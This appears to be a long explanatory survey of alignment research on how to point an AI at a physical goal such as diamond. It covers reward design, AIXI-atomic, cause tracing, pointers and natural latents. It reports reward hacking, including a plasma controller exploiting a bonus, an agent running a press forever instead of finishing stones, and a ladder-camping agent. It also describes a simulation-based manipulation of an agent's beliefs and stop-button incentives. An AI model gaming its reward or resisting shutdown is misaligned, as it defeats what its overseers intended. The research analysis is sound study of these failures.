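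The most ambitious recent reward covers the start of a discharge, when a small plasma resting against the wall has to grow and then detach. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one controller in simulation for a whole family of targets on EAST. It detached the plasma in 86 per cent of 1,024 test scenarios and kept it detached to the end in 58 per cent. The worst component also dominates their reward, but a controller could still score well by holding the plasma steady against the wall without attempting to detach it. They therefore added a full point per step for being in the detached phase. The controller learned to detach the plasma, but around the transition it stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified, apparently because the bonus outweighed the brief loss of accuracy.

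### Can non-experts write reward functions?

Plasma physicists working with DeepMind are unusual users. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested people with much less training, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen participants watched videos of a simulated robot or car carrying a suitcase, stacking blocks, or driving a passenger while keeping a battery charged, and tried to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. Each participant did all three tasks twice, once by ticking the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and once by giving points for actions taken while certain facts were true (a reward function). The researchers checked the reward functions by computing the best behaviour under each and comparing it with the video.

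The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right than reward functions, but participants wrote a correct goal in only 8 of 45 cases (18 per cent) and a correct reward function in 21 of 45 (47 per cent). The most common mistake in the goals was to include a condition that was true during the task but not at the end. For example, participants ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end.

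Two follow-ups left little or no gap between goals and reward functions. When five new participants saw videos that highlighted which facts stopped being true, they got 73 per cent of goals and 67 per cent of reward functions right. Another fifteen did only the suitcase task, giving points for facts without mentioning actions, and got 67 per cent of each right. A separate group of fifteen picked the video that matched a given objective, and were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for reward functions.

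Reward functions took more effort to write, however. Each took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal. Participants rated the workload at 12.7 for reward functions and 9.4 for goals on a 20-point scale, and 87 per cent found goals easier to specify. The lead for reward functions in the main study was also partly due to how answers were marked. Four of the 21 reward functions marked correct would have allowed behaviour other than that in the video, whereas incomplete goals were marked wrong. Without those four, reward functions still lead by 17 correct answers to 8.

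The study is small, and Rani and colleagues call its findings preliminary. In each task, participants chose from a menu of six or seven facts that the researchers had already defined and connected to the simulation. They didn't have to decide whether a suitcase half on the platform counted as having arrived, or find "suitcase" in a learned model. The results suggest that ordinary people can do the arithmetic of rewards once somebody else has supplied the quantities.

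### Rewarding the means

Ticking "holding the suitcase" confuses a step towards the goal with the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slight confusion of this kind in a reward function can be disastrous. Their example has three states and is easy to adapt to the diamond laboratory. An agent waits for a shipment of carbon, which arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. It then runs a press for one step and loses 1 point. On the next step it finishes a stone, earns 100 points and starts waiting again. The agent can also keep the press running indefinitely without finishing the stone.

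An average round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose an engineer tries to encourage the agent by raising the score for each step with the press running from −1 to +5. Finishing stones then earns (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 per step, but leaving the press running earns 5 per step. The agent never makes another diamond, and by the original reward it scores −1 at every step, the worst average possible. Even a score of +1 would have the same effect, since finishing stones would then average 101/102, just under 1.

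Marklund and colleagues express the confusion with two functions. The true reward r(s) is what a state is worth in itself. The value V(s) measures how much reward a good agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. The running press has a low reward and a high value. A faulty reward function mixes the two:

r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s),

where β is the degree of confusion, and multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if the final prize is large enough and the wait long enough. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2 per cent is sufficient.

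Engineers often mix reward and value deliberately, because rewarding intermediate steps speeds up learning. The two can also get mixed when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. A person shown two clips will tend to prefer the one in which the press is running, because the press will produce a diamond. A common learning method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people look ahead, and the clips are single steps from the same starting state, this method learns V plus a constant instead of r, given unlimited data. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent had learned its reward from human feedback, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

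The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make the same problem likely elsewhere. The states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with low reward but high value is easy to stay in. The definition of the diamond goal therefore matters in practice. If the agent earns points for each stone it delivers, the rewarding moment passes and both conditions can hold. If it earns points at every step for the diamond already in the box, it can remain in the rewarding state, and a small bonus for running the press is much less likely to draw it away. The bonus for a detached plasma on EAST was fairly safe for the same reason, since the operators wanted to keep the plasma detached.

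Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to encourage progress without this risk in 1999. The engineer adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. In the press example, the agent would gain 5 points on starting the press and lose 5 on finishing, so leaving the press running would earn nothing extra.

### Tegmark's physics challenge

The physicist Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that defining a quantity more carefully could ever make a goal safe for a superintelligent AI. Goals stated in human terms may turn out to be meaningless. For example, an AI told to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven might discover that there are no souls. Tegmark argues that the only programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined as the AI becomes more intelligent are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as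 energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. But we know of no such goal that would also guarantee humanity's survival. Tegmark adds that people came about by chance and don't seem to be the best solution to any precisely stated physics problem, so an AI with a rigorous physical goal could achieve it better by eliminating them.

Diamond shows that even physical terms can be less exact than Tegmark suggests. As two bonded atoms move apart, the electron density between them falls gradually, so a chemist who wants to count covalent bonds has to choose a cut-off distance. For stones in a laboratory, every sensible cut-off gives practically the same count. In very hot or highly compressed carbon, the counts could differ, and an agent free to make diamond anywhere might seek out conditions in which its cut-off gives the highest count. New discoveries in physics might also undermine the definition.

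Whether physical goals leave room for people depends mostly on the scope of those goals. The claim that they leave none is convincing for a program that maximises diamond throughout the universe, since every power station that people use could be making diamond instead. But Tegmark accepts that winning a chess game or driving to a destination is a clear-cut goal, because the context and time are limited. The tokamak reward is also limited, to one vessel for a second or so. "At least 40 grams in this box by Friday" is a physical goal too, and it leaves room for people.

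A limited goal is not automatically safe. An agent that scores 1 for reaching 40 grams of diamond and 0 otherwise still gains from raising its chance of success from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent, so it may use a great many resources on guards and spare diamonds unless its reward function penalizes resource use. The obvious remedy is to limit its electricity and forbid it to harm anyone. Electricity is easy to measure in physical units, but harm to a person is not, and if the agent is to avoid harm by planning, somebody has to locate people as well as diamond in its world model.

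## Searching a model for the concept by its structure

The chemist's definition describes carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. If a world model represents this structure somewhere, a programmer could try to write a program that reads the model, finds the structure and returns how much of it there is. How hard this is depends on what the programmer knows in advance about the model's form. Theorists began with an agent whose models can take any form.

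### Hypotheses of any form

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predicted observations and rewards. It discards the programs whose predictions have failed and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted average of predicted reward. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

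To make AIXI maximise diamond, a programmer would have to replace the reward that q predicts with D(q), the amount of diamond in the world that q describes. According to Arbital, nobody knows how to write D, because the programmer can read only the webcam images that q predicts, and the rest of q could work in any way. One program might simulate the laboratory atom by atom, while another with the same output might read the images from a long table and represent no diamond. Even if the programmer knew that q contained a perfect atomic simulation, there would be no general rule for finding the atoms in it.

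Arbital gives the extreme example of a program that predicts the agent's observations well by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and getting that civilisation to make the predictions. D would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thinking and search that thinking for a concept resembling diamond. Even then, D would succeed only if the civilisation had already calculated how much diamond there was in the agent's world.

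### Fixing the representation in advance

The obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a format that the programmer has chosen. Arbital imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their format, a universe is a huge list of atoms. Each entry has a number for the element, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. D is then easy to write:

D(u) = the number of type-6 atoms in u that have bonds to exactly four type-6 atoms.

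Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. It works as follows:

1. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, and gives each one a prior probability.
2. It translates each universe into predicted observations, for example by turning simulated light at the webcam into webcam data.
3. It updates the probabilities as real observations arrive.
4. For each action, it runs D on the future of every universe and averages the results by probability, assuming that its later self will go on learning and maximising diamond.
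5. It takes the action with the highest average.

This setup sidesteps two difficulties. Classical physics wrongly predicts that hot objects give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so the programmers patch the simulation to match their observations. Nothing in an atomic universe identifies which part of it is the agent, so the programmers also assume that it contains a single, impossibly powerful computer, which is the agent's own.

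The agent fails in our universe because real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. None of its hypotheses describes such a world directly, but it can't reject them all, because their probabilities have to add up to one. So it has to settle on the simplest arrangement of classical atoms that reproduces its data. According to Arbital, that arrangement is an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

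Ordinary learning leads to this, though it seems absurd. Suppose the giant computer starts out a trillion times less probable than an ordinary atomic world, and each quantum experiment gives a result that is ten times more likely if the computer exists. After 12 independent experiments, the two hypotheses are equally probable. After 20, the computer hypothesis is a hundred million times more probable than the atomic one.

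D still returns a number, but it now counts the carbon in and around the giant computer. The stones in the laboratory have become patterns in the computer's memory, so putting another one in the box does not change the count. The agent will try to increase the diamond in the imagined outer world, but Arbital does not predict how it would behave. Arbital compares this agent to one that cares only about diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms. Giving every universe made of quarks a probability of zero has the same effect on behaviour as giving them all the same utility.

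Programmers today would include quantum mechanics, which would prevent this particular failure, but a new discovery in physics could cause it again. The same could happen with anything else the agent needs to predict that has no place in the fixed format. A good learner will represent it indirectly, and the counting rule doesn't cover indirect representations.

### Models with readable parts

Arbital therefore looks for a compromise between AIXI and AIXI-atomic. The hypotheses should be general enough to explain any sequence of observations a computer could produce, but should all use a format whose parts the programmer understands. Arbital calls a probability distribution over such hypotheses a transparent prior.

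A dynamic Bayesian network is a simple example. It consists of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which others from one moment to the next. A program can follow the arrows backwards, so "the cause of this picture" has a definite meaning in the network, but not in an arbitrary program. However, the best network might simulate some other program, which would bring back the problem with AIXI-atomic.

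Arbital suggests using a richer language, with objects, causal relations and categories grouped by similarity. The hope is that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would contain a list of categories that the programmer knows how to find, with diamond already on it, say as number 803,844. The programmer would then only need to work out which number was diamond's.

Nobody has built such a language for the whole world. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes to get one by compression. A powerful algorithm would compress a large, varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. That description would state each regularity once and reuse it, much as people understand a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells.

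Python might be a poor language for describing the universe, in which case the description would start by defining a better one. *Research Agenda* argues that an unreadable definition, such as a neural network, would make the description too long. A network with a million 16-bit parameters adds 16 million bits, whereas a thousand lines of code, at 40 characters a line, add 320,000. The shortest definitions should therefore come in small steps that a person can follow.

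This argument holds only if short programs can capture the regularities in the world, and it doesn't explain how to find those programs. *Research Agenda* describes the theory as well developed for one part of the task, which is learning a higher-level thing, such as a cell, from its components. It offers a conceptual picture but no mathematics yet for recognising a familiar thing in a new form, and only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into usable sets. One commenter thought the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the field that studies how computers can write programs from examples. The reply was that a different line of theory might make the problem much easier. For now, the transparent model remains an assumption.

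### Matching a description

If the model is readable, a programmer could search it for anything with the structure of diamond. Arbital sketches a rule that looks for groups of six things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, where each group shares some of its parts with four similar neighbours arranged in a tetrahedron. The parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the rule doesn't depend on their names or on a category number, so the programmer could run it again whenever the model changed.

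The rule excludes carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon, although Arbital's own definition of diamond includes it. An atom passes only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, which is true of 0.989⁵, or about 94.6 per cent, of the atoms inside a natural diamond. An agent could therefore raise its score by nearly 6 per cent just by purifying its carbon.

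Without the numbers, the rule would also match silicon and germanium, whose crystals have the same lattice as diamond, with each atom bonded to four others of the same element. If the rule also leaves out the tetrahedron, and the model includes street maps, it will match road junctions in cities laid out on a grid. If the model represents a stone only by its hardness and sparkle, the rule will match nothing. The programmer therefore has to guess how the model will represent diamond before searching for it.

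When several things match, Arbital advises against having the agent weight each one by its probability and maximize the expected score. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its goal refers to diamond and a 40 per cent chance that it refers to silicon. Its budget will buy 10 grams of diamond or 100 grams of silicon. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for diamond and 0.4 × 100 = 40 for silicon, so the agent fills the box with silicon even though it thinks its goal more likely refers to diamond.

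Arbital suggests having the agent ask its programmers instead, but then the agent has to know who they are. It could search its model for the agents that caused its code to exist, but that search can fail in the same ways as the search for diamond. If the definition says that programmers are made of carbon atoms, an agent whose model contains only quantum fields may not find any. Defining the programmers as whatever types on a certain keyboard avoids the search, but the agent could then type the answers itself. A commenter on Arbital, however, expected that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is would also work under a new physical theory.

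### Tracing the causes of a picture

A programmer can also start from the agent's observations. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI various objects through a webcam and says which ones are strawberries. The teacher wants the AI to learn that strawberries are objects that cause the pixels, rather than patterns of pixels, which a picture of a strawberry could also produce.

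In a causal network, a program could start from the labelled images and follow the arrows back. The trouble is that every picture has a long chain of causes. For the diamond box, the results could include these:

| Cause the program settles on | What would satisfy the goal |
|---|---|
| Light reaching the lens | A photograph or hologram |
| The surface of the stone | Glass with a thin coating of diamond |
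| The stone | Diamond |
| A technician's decision to show a stone | Persuading or forcing the technician |

Yudkowsky specifies a "proximal", or nearby, cause. This rules out the technician, but the light is even nearer than the stone. Varied examples would help. A hologram labelled "not diamond" would count against the light, and a stone that a robot placed in the box would count against the technician.

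The programmer could also require the result to match the structural description, since the two searches tend to fail in different ways. Silicon has the right lattice but doesn't cause pictures of clear stones, because it looks like grey metal. Light does cause the pictures, but it isn't made of atoms with four neighbours. With both requirements in place, coated glass would earn points only for its coating.

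Yudkowsky's proposed test for progress on this problem is to demonstrate an algorithm that has a causal model of its surroundings, can learn concepts about any part of that model, including the pixels, and can pursue a goal it has learned. The algorithm must also be able to fool its own senses but pursue the real goal anyway. Hibbard's agent with the hidden switch met part of this test, since it could override its sensor and chose not to. But Hibbard gave it the goal as a written specification, so it did not have to learn the concept from examples.

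### Simulated evidence

Tracing causes relies on the agent's beliefs about where its observations come from. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, noticed that an outsider might be able to manipulate those beliefs. *Probable environment hacking* explains that a distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs that cannot tell themselves apart from the agent in the laboratory. If it simulated 999,999 of them, and the agent thought it was equally likely to be any of them or the original, the agent would put the chance of being in a real laboratory at one in a million. The most likely cause of its diamond pictures would then be whatever the superintelligence chose to put in the simulation. AIXI-atomic arrives at a similar belief without anyone deceiving it.

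The superintelligence might do this to gain influence over everything the agent will later control, which could be worth far more than the resources used for the simulations. Making the agent expect the simulations without running them would take even fewer resources. The attack would work by default if the agent reasons about the causes of its observations, believes that distant superintelligences are likely to have such plans, and has a goal that depends on what it believes those causes to be. *Probable environment hacking* recommends keeping most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences. It also favours a check that works through a direct input, such as a switch that people can press.

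Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, thought the danger depended on how convinced the agent was that it was in a simulation. If this belief causes only a few errors, people can correct them, provided that a few errors aren't enough to cause a disaster. This condition is hard to meet because every prediction system might go wrong at once. An agent that was 99.999 per cent sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano would call that a failure of learning, since after a hundred wrong predictions the agent should have concluded that it wasn't in a simulation.

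The arithmetic supports this if simulations tend to have noticeable flaws. Suppose each day in a simulation has an even chance of revealing something odd. An agent that starts out 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation would then need only 17 ordinary days to bring its confidence down to about a half. But a simulator could keep everything ordinary until the one decision that mattered, and then the agent would learn nothing from the ordinary days.

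In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked whether the belief would be an error. If a superintelligence really were running a million copies, a method that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano considered giving every copy equal weight a critical learning failure, and pointed out that AIXI would also give some weight to simple predictors that reject the simulation argument.

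This objection is very speculative, and it doesn't affect an agent that never thinks about distant superintelligences. But it does count against cause tracing as a complete solution for very capable agents, because a goal defined by the causes of pictures changes whenever the agent's beliefs about those causes change.

### Building in labelled parts

Programmers could try to avoid the search by putting labelled parts into the model before it learns anything. Holtman considers this almost routine engineering. In a causal network, each node has a rule that determines its value, and a programmer can write some of the rules by hand and let the agent learn the rest.

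Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might learn as the brain does, objected in an online discussion with Holtman that programmers can't list everything an agent will encounter, so the agent has to be able to add its own nodes. These new nodes would be unlabelled, even if the programmers had labelled all five million of theirs. One might stand for a chess tactic and the next for a piece of Styrofoam stuck to the robot's leg. Byrnes asked what would make the agent use the labelled node for a thing instead of adding a second, unlabelled one, especially if the labelled node missed much of what the agent had learned.

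Suppose a programmer supplies a node called "diamond", based on hardness and density, and attaches the reward to it. The agent then builds its own node that predicts the stones' behaviour better. It stops using the labelled node, so the reward stops rising as the box fills. Or the agent might start using the labelled node for some other hard crystal. Byrnes was mainly concerned about built-in models of people. An agent that applied such a model to teddy bears might trade off people's welfare against the bears', and an agent that understood people through nodes it had built itself might disregard their welfare altogether.

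Holtman replied that the labelled parts could be much larger. In the diagrams of *Counterfactual Planning*, a single node stands for the whole state of the agent's surroundings at one time step, and other nodes stand for actions and rewards. A learned transition rule, L(s′, s, a), leads from each state to the next. Everything the agent knows about stones, drills and people is inside L, and the designer doesn't have to decode it.

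These coarse parts are enough for some safety measures. The designer can end the diagram after N steps, so that the agent doesn't plan any further ahead. The designer can also leave the effect of a stop button out of the diagram. The agent then plans as though it would keep working after someone pressed the button, so it has no direct incentive to stop them from pressing it.

However, this doesn't solve Byrnes's problem for a goal like diamond. An agent is unlikely to form a second node for "everything at step five", but a node for everything doesn't show where the diamond is. The reward would still have to be computed from predicted sensor readings, or from a model that already lists its objects in readable form.

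Even a coarse label can lose its connection to the thing it names. Holtman describes a version of L that ignores a, its input for the agent's action. If the agent has learned how its own computer works, L could instead predict the robot's movements from the computer's predicted output. This version would fit all the past data because the computer's output and the agent's action had always agreed. Holtman expects random actions during learning and a preference for simpler functions to prevent this together in most cases. The agent can easily randomize its actions because it controls them, but testing a "diamond" node in the same way would require varying the amount of diamond independently of everything that usually goes with it.

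### Searching for a person's goal

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes to search instead for a person, the operator, and work out what that person wants. It assumes an agent like EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that needs less data, with a world model trained only to predict observations and a separate search for good actions. A component called the Agentometer, together with a program for recognising the operator, estimates the operator's policy from the model's internals. Another component, the Utiliscope, turns that policy into a probability distribution over utility functions. The agent then chooses actions by planning to satisfy those utility functions.

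The Utiliscope relies on a definition of intelligence that ignores how an agent works and considers only how well it achieves a goal. For a utility function U, the operator's intelligence is

g(U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the operator's policy).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10. Each candidate goal then gets the weight

w(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) × 2^(g(U)),

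where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The formula favours goals that are simple and that the operator is good at achieving.

Suppose the operator is a mineralogist who fills the box with diamond but sometimes drops a stone. The goal "diamond in the box" might take 40 bits to describe and give g = 60, for a weight of 2^20. A goal that includes dropping those stones would make the mineralogist look more competent, with g = 65, but if it took 70 bits to describe, its weight would be only 2^(−5). The simple goal would then have about 34 million times the weight, so the dropped stones would correctly count as mistakes.

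The result depends on the model's language. If diamond took 90 bits to express in the model's variables, its weight would fall to 2^(−30). A variable that merely tends to rise as the box fills might take 10 bits and give g = 58. Its weight would then be 2^48, and the agent would pursue it instead of diamond. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that an unfamiliar ontology combined with a preference for simplicity could produce strange goals. The problem of locating the concept therefore remains, although the programmer no longer has to describe diamond.

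The search could also find the wrong agent. A chess program may score higher than a person on g and have a simpler goal, and even evolution or a thermometer might qualify as an agent. The program that recognises the operator would have to exclude these reliably. The result also depends on the test situations. If the comparison with random policies starts from the present moment, an operator who is about to die will look incompetent at everything. If it covers all possible environments and favours simple ones, it will mostly measure performance in worlds unlike ours. People also may not resemble maximisers of any utility function they would endorse.

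A reader pointed out that scoring the future by the present goal, which protects an agent from tampering with its reward function, can also remove its reason to learn what the goal is. In the example of diamond and silicon, an agent that treats the operator's answer as evidence about its true goal expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 from asking. If it instead scores every future by its present 60–40 mixture of goals, it values the diamond it might buy after asking at only 6, so asking is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 40 = 19.6. Buying silicon at once is worth 40, so it doesn't ask.

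The proposal tests the formula only on a simple example with a few possible goals, policies and environments. Applying it to a trained network would require a way to list the network's computations and to work out how other policies would do in place of the operator's. According to the proposal, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify those computations. The proposal suggests searching through parts of the network or regions of its internal activity, but this can succeed only if the network represents people and their goals in some recognisable form.

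## Whether a learned model contains the concept

In the early eighteenth century, many chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from wood or metal as it burned. An agent asked to collect as much phlogiston as possible would not find it in a modern model of combustion, because there is no such substance. Diamond does exist, but the agent can still fail to find it in its model if the model makes its predictions without representing diamond.

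### Values attached to a person's own model

The alignment theorist John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an ideal planner whose world model consists of variables connected by cause and effect. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them rather than observing them directly. The mineralogist observes light, but infers the stone, its atoms and the fact that it is diamond. The person's values depend on latent variables, and the pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to them, if any do.

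The person's own estimates can't stand in for the things they estimate, because the mineralogist wants diamond in the box rather than a belief that it is there. People also want things they can never check. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You might never find out if the engraver left your name off, but you would still want it to be there.

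People also haven't calculated the total value of everything they care about. If a person's utility is f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … over a vast number of variables, and a decision affects only X₃, the person needs to compare only the values of f(X₃) for each option. This is how people can care about strangers they have never thought about.

An agent that plans with the person's model inherits that model's mistakes. If it plans with a better model of its own, the variables the person cares about may not be defined in that model. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that does this and learns only that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news, so it favours worlds where killings go unreported. He concludes that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult". The choice of diamond as a test case rests on the same view.

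### A match without a matching variable

A model may contain everything needed to evaluate a goal without having any one variable for it. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, uses depression as an example. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. A model could accurately represent every symptom and the links between them without having a variable for depression. People would still want the agent to reduce depression, and the agent would have the information to do so.

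Demski suggests that people can rely on an agent's variables without sharing them if they have good reason to think that the agent's estimate tracks the true value, perhaps better than their own does, as a patient trusts an experienced psychiatrist. The estimate has to track the true value because an agent that aimed to agree with people's estimates could succeed by misleading them.

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, shows how a goal could apply to many different models. The person starts with a rough model that has states z and a reward r(z). For the box, z could be the number of grams of diamond, and r(z) that same number. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has its own states s, along with a map ι that translates every s into a state of the rough model. The reward is then

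R(s) = r(ι(s)).

The map ι must preserve transitions, so if s leads to s′ in the detailed hypothesis, the rough model must allow ι(s) to lead to ι(s′). Kosoy leaves the rough model's probabilities partly unspecified so that many kinds of physics can fit it.

This makes clear what a match would be, since r(ι(s)) is the function f the engineer is looking for. But Kosoy's agent considers only hypotheses that already come with a map. It is more flexible than AIXI-atomic, which allowed only classical atoms, but it still assigns zero probability to any world the rough model cannot describe. Nobody has written such a map for a trained network like MuZero, whose hidden state is an unlabelled array of numbers.

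Kosoy points out that people are learners too. They do not hold one fixed model, so what they want should make sense under every hypothesis they take seriously. A chemist who suspected that phlogiston might not exist would probably have had some idea of what to ask for instead.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Different minds have some of the same reasons to form concepts because they observe the same world. Wentworth's example is trees. They are all over the Earth, and by examining one you can learn something about the others, so even an alien that thinks very differently from us could benefit from noticing the pattern.

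*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's research programme, explains the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon obscures the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, so the mouse gains nothing by tracking it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and would matter to almost any other animal nearby. If most details are useless to everyone, different minds should end up with similar summaries.

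They separate this from the stronger claim that the useful summaries are distinct. One agent might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another might track only a combination of the two, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. There are endless such combinations. The search for diamond has a clear answer only if agents settle on something like the first description.

There is some evidence that a learned model would contain the concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Trained networks also contain many features that people can recognise. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

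### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee, and they found conditions under which one model's variable must be recoverable from another's. Take a mineralogist and an agent who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The mineralogist's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
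- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, a supplier sends sealed parcels, each containing either only diamonds or only glass. The mineralogist takes two stones from one parcel and tests each for hardness and heat conduction. X₁ and X₂ are the two sets of results, and Λ is the material. The results are correlated because both stones come from the same parcel. Λ satisfies mediation because, once you know the material, the remaining errors in one set of results don't help you predict those in the other. It satisfies redundancy because either set of results is enough to identify the material.

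Suppose the agent has some other latent variable that fully explains why the two sets of results are correlated. Whatever form that variable takes, it must carry all the information the stones share, so it must determine their material. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones are guaranteed to be determined by every such variable. The agent could use the raw results for either stone as its latent, so a concept with this guarantee must be computable from either stone's results alone.

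The theorem allows for tests that make mistakes. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then the agent's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. With equal numbers of diamond and glass parcels, and a test that is wrong 1 per cent of the time either way, ε₂ is about 0.081 bits. The agent's latent then leaves at most 0.16 bits, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Each batch almost always shows whether heads or tails is more common, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so the bound is about 0.12 bits.

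The guarantee applies more easily to the kind of stone than to the amount in the box. If X₁ describes the left half of the box and X₂ the right half, redundancy fails because neither half determines the total weight of diamond. If X₁ and X₂ are instead thorough inspections of the closed box on Monday and Tuesday, each determines the weight, so an agent whose latent explains the connection between the two days must have that information. But that latent will also contain everything else that stays the same overnight, including the position of every stone.

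Both parties must also predict the same observations. For example, a theorem about hardness tests does not apply to an agent that sees only photographs in which glass and diamond look identical.

### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their critique before the 2025 theorem, but parts of it still apply. Their most important objection for finding diamond is that information theory ignores how hard information is to use. A well-encrypted message determines the original text, but someone without the computing power to break the code can't read it. An agent's latent could determine a stone's material in the same sense. The agent has to compute R(s) millions of times while planning, so an f that takes centuries to evaluate would be useless. Wentworth agreed that the theory lacked an account of encoding and said it had become his main focus.

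Another objection is that whether information is redundant depends on the choice of observations. If two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right, either position tells you which side they are on, so this fact is redundant. But physicists could describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that there is a naturally preferred way to divide things up, because influences are local in space and time. The critics remained doubtful because physicists consider the centre of mass a reasonable variable.

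Some of the older results held only at infinite distance, so they are hard to apply to a gear, whose speed matters to people nearby but not to anyone very far away. The 2025 theorem improves on this by including finite errors. However, no theorem yet shows that learning systems will settle on natural latents, or that these latents divide into separate concepts such as diamond and glass. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that systems with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that is sufficient.

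The requirement that both models make the same predictions also cannot always be relaxed to close agreement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* reports a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are close, by a standard measure, but their natural latents are very different. In an extreme case, one agent is almost certain that two sensors will record the same random string of a million bits, and the other is almost certain that the two strings will be unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by at most about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole string, and the second agent's is empty. In practice, looking at both strings would soon show which agent was right, so this is a bigger problem for rare events than for things an agent sees every day.

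An earlier, looser definition of a natural latent required three variables, each of which explains the correlation between the other two. The announcement of *Natural Latents* mentions a proof that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one exists too. That proof, published as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed only in August 2026. The guarantee for strict latents never depended on this result, but the result affects how often researchers can expect to find strict latents.

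### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent that chooses actions without an explicit world model may still have learned one that can be searched. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned to predict its environment, whether or not its designers gave it a model. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, and the agent may fail more often than the best possible agent, by a proportion of at most δ.

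The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways and sees which one it attempts. For example, the goal might be to run a reactor ten times and get diamond either at most three times or at least four times, with the agent committing itself in advance. A competent agent will pick the likelier option, and by moving the dividing line the experimenter can find the probability that one run succeeds. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

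√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent achieves goals with 51 sub-goals at least 90 per cent as reliably as the best possible agent, the probability recovered for an event with a true probability of 50 per cent is within about 10.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, the error could be 2.1 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about rare events. An agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned any model.

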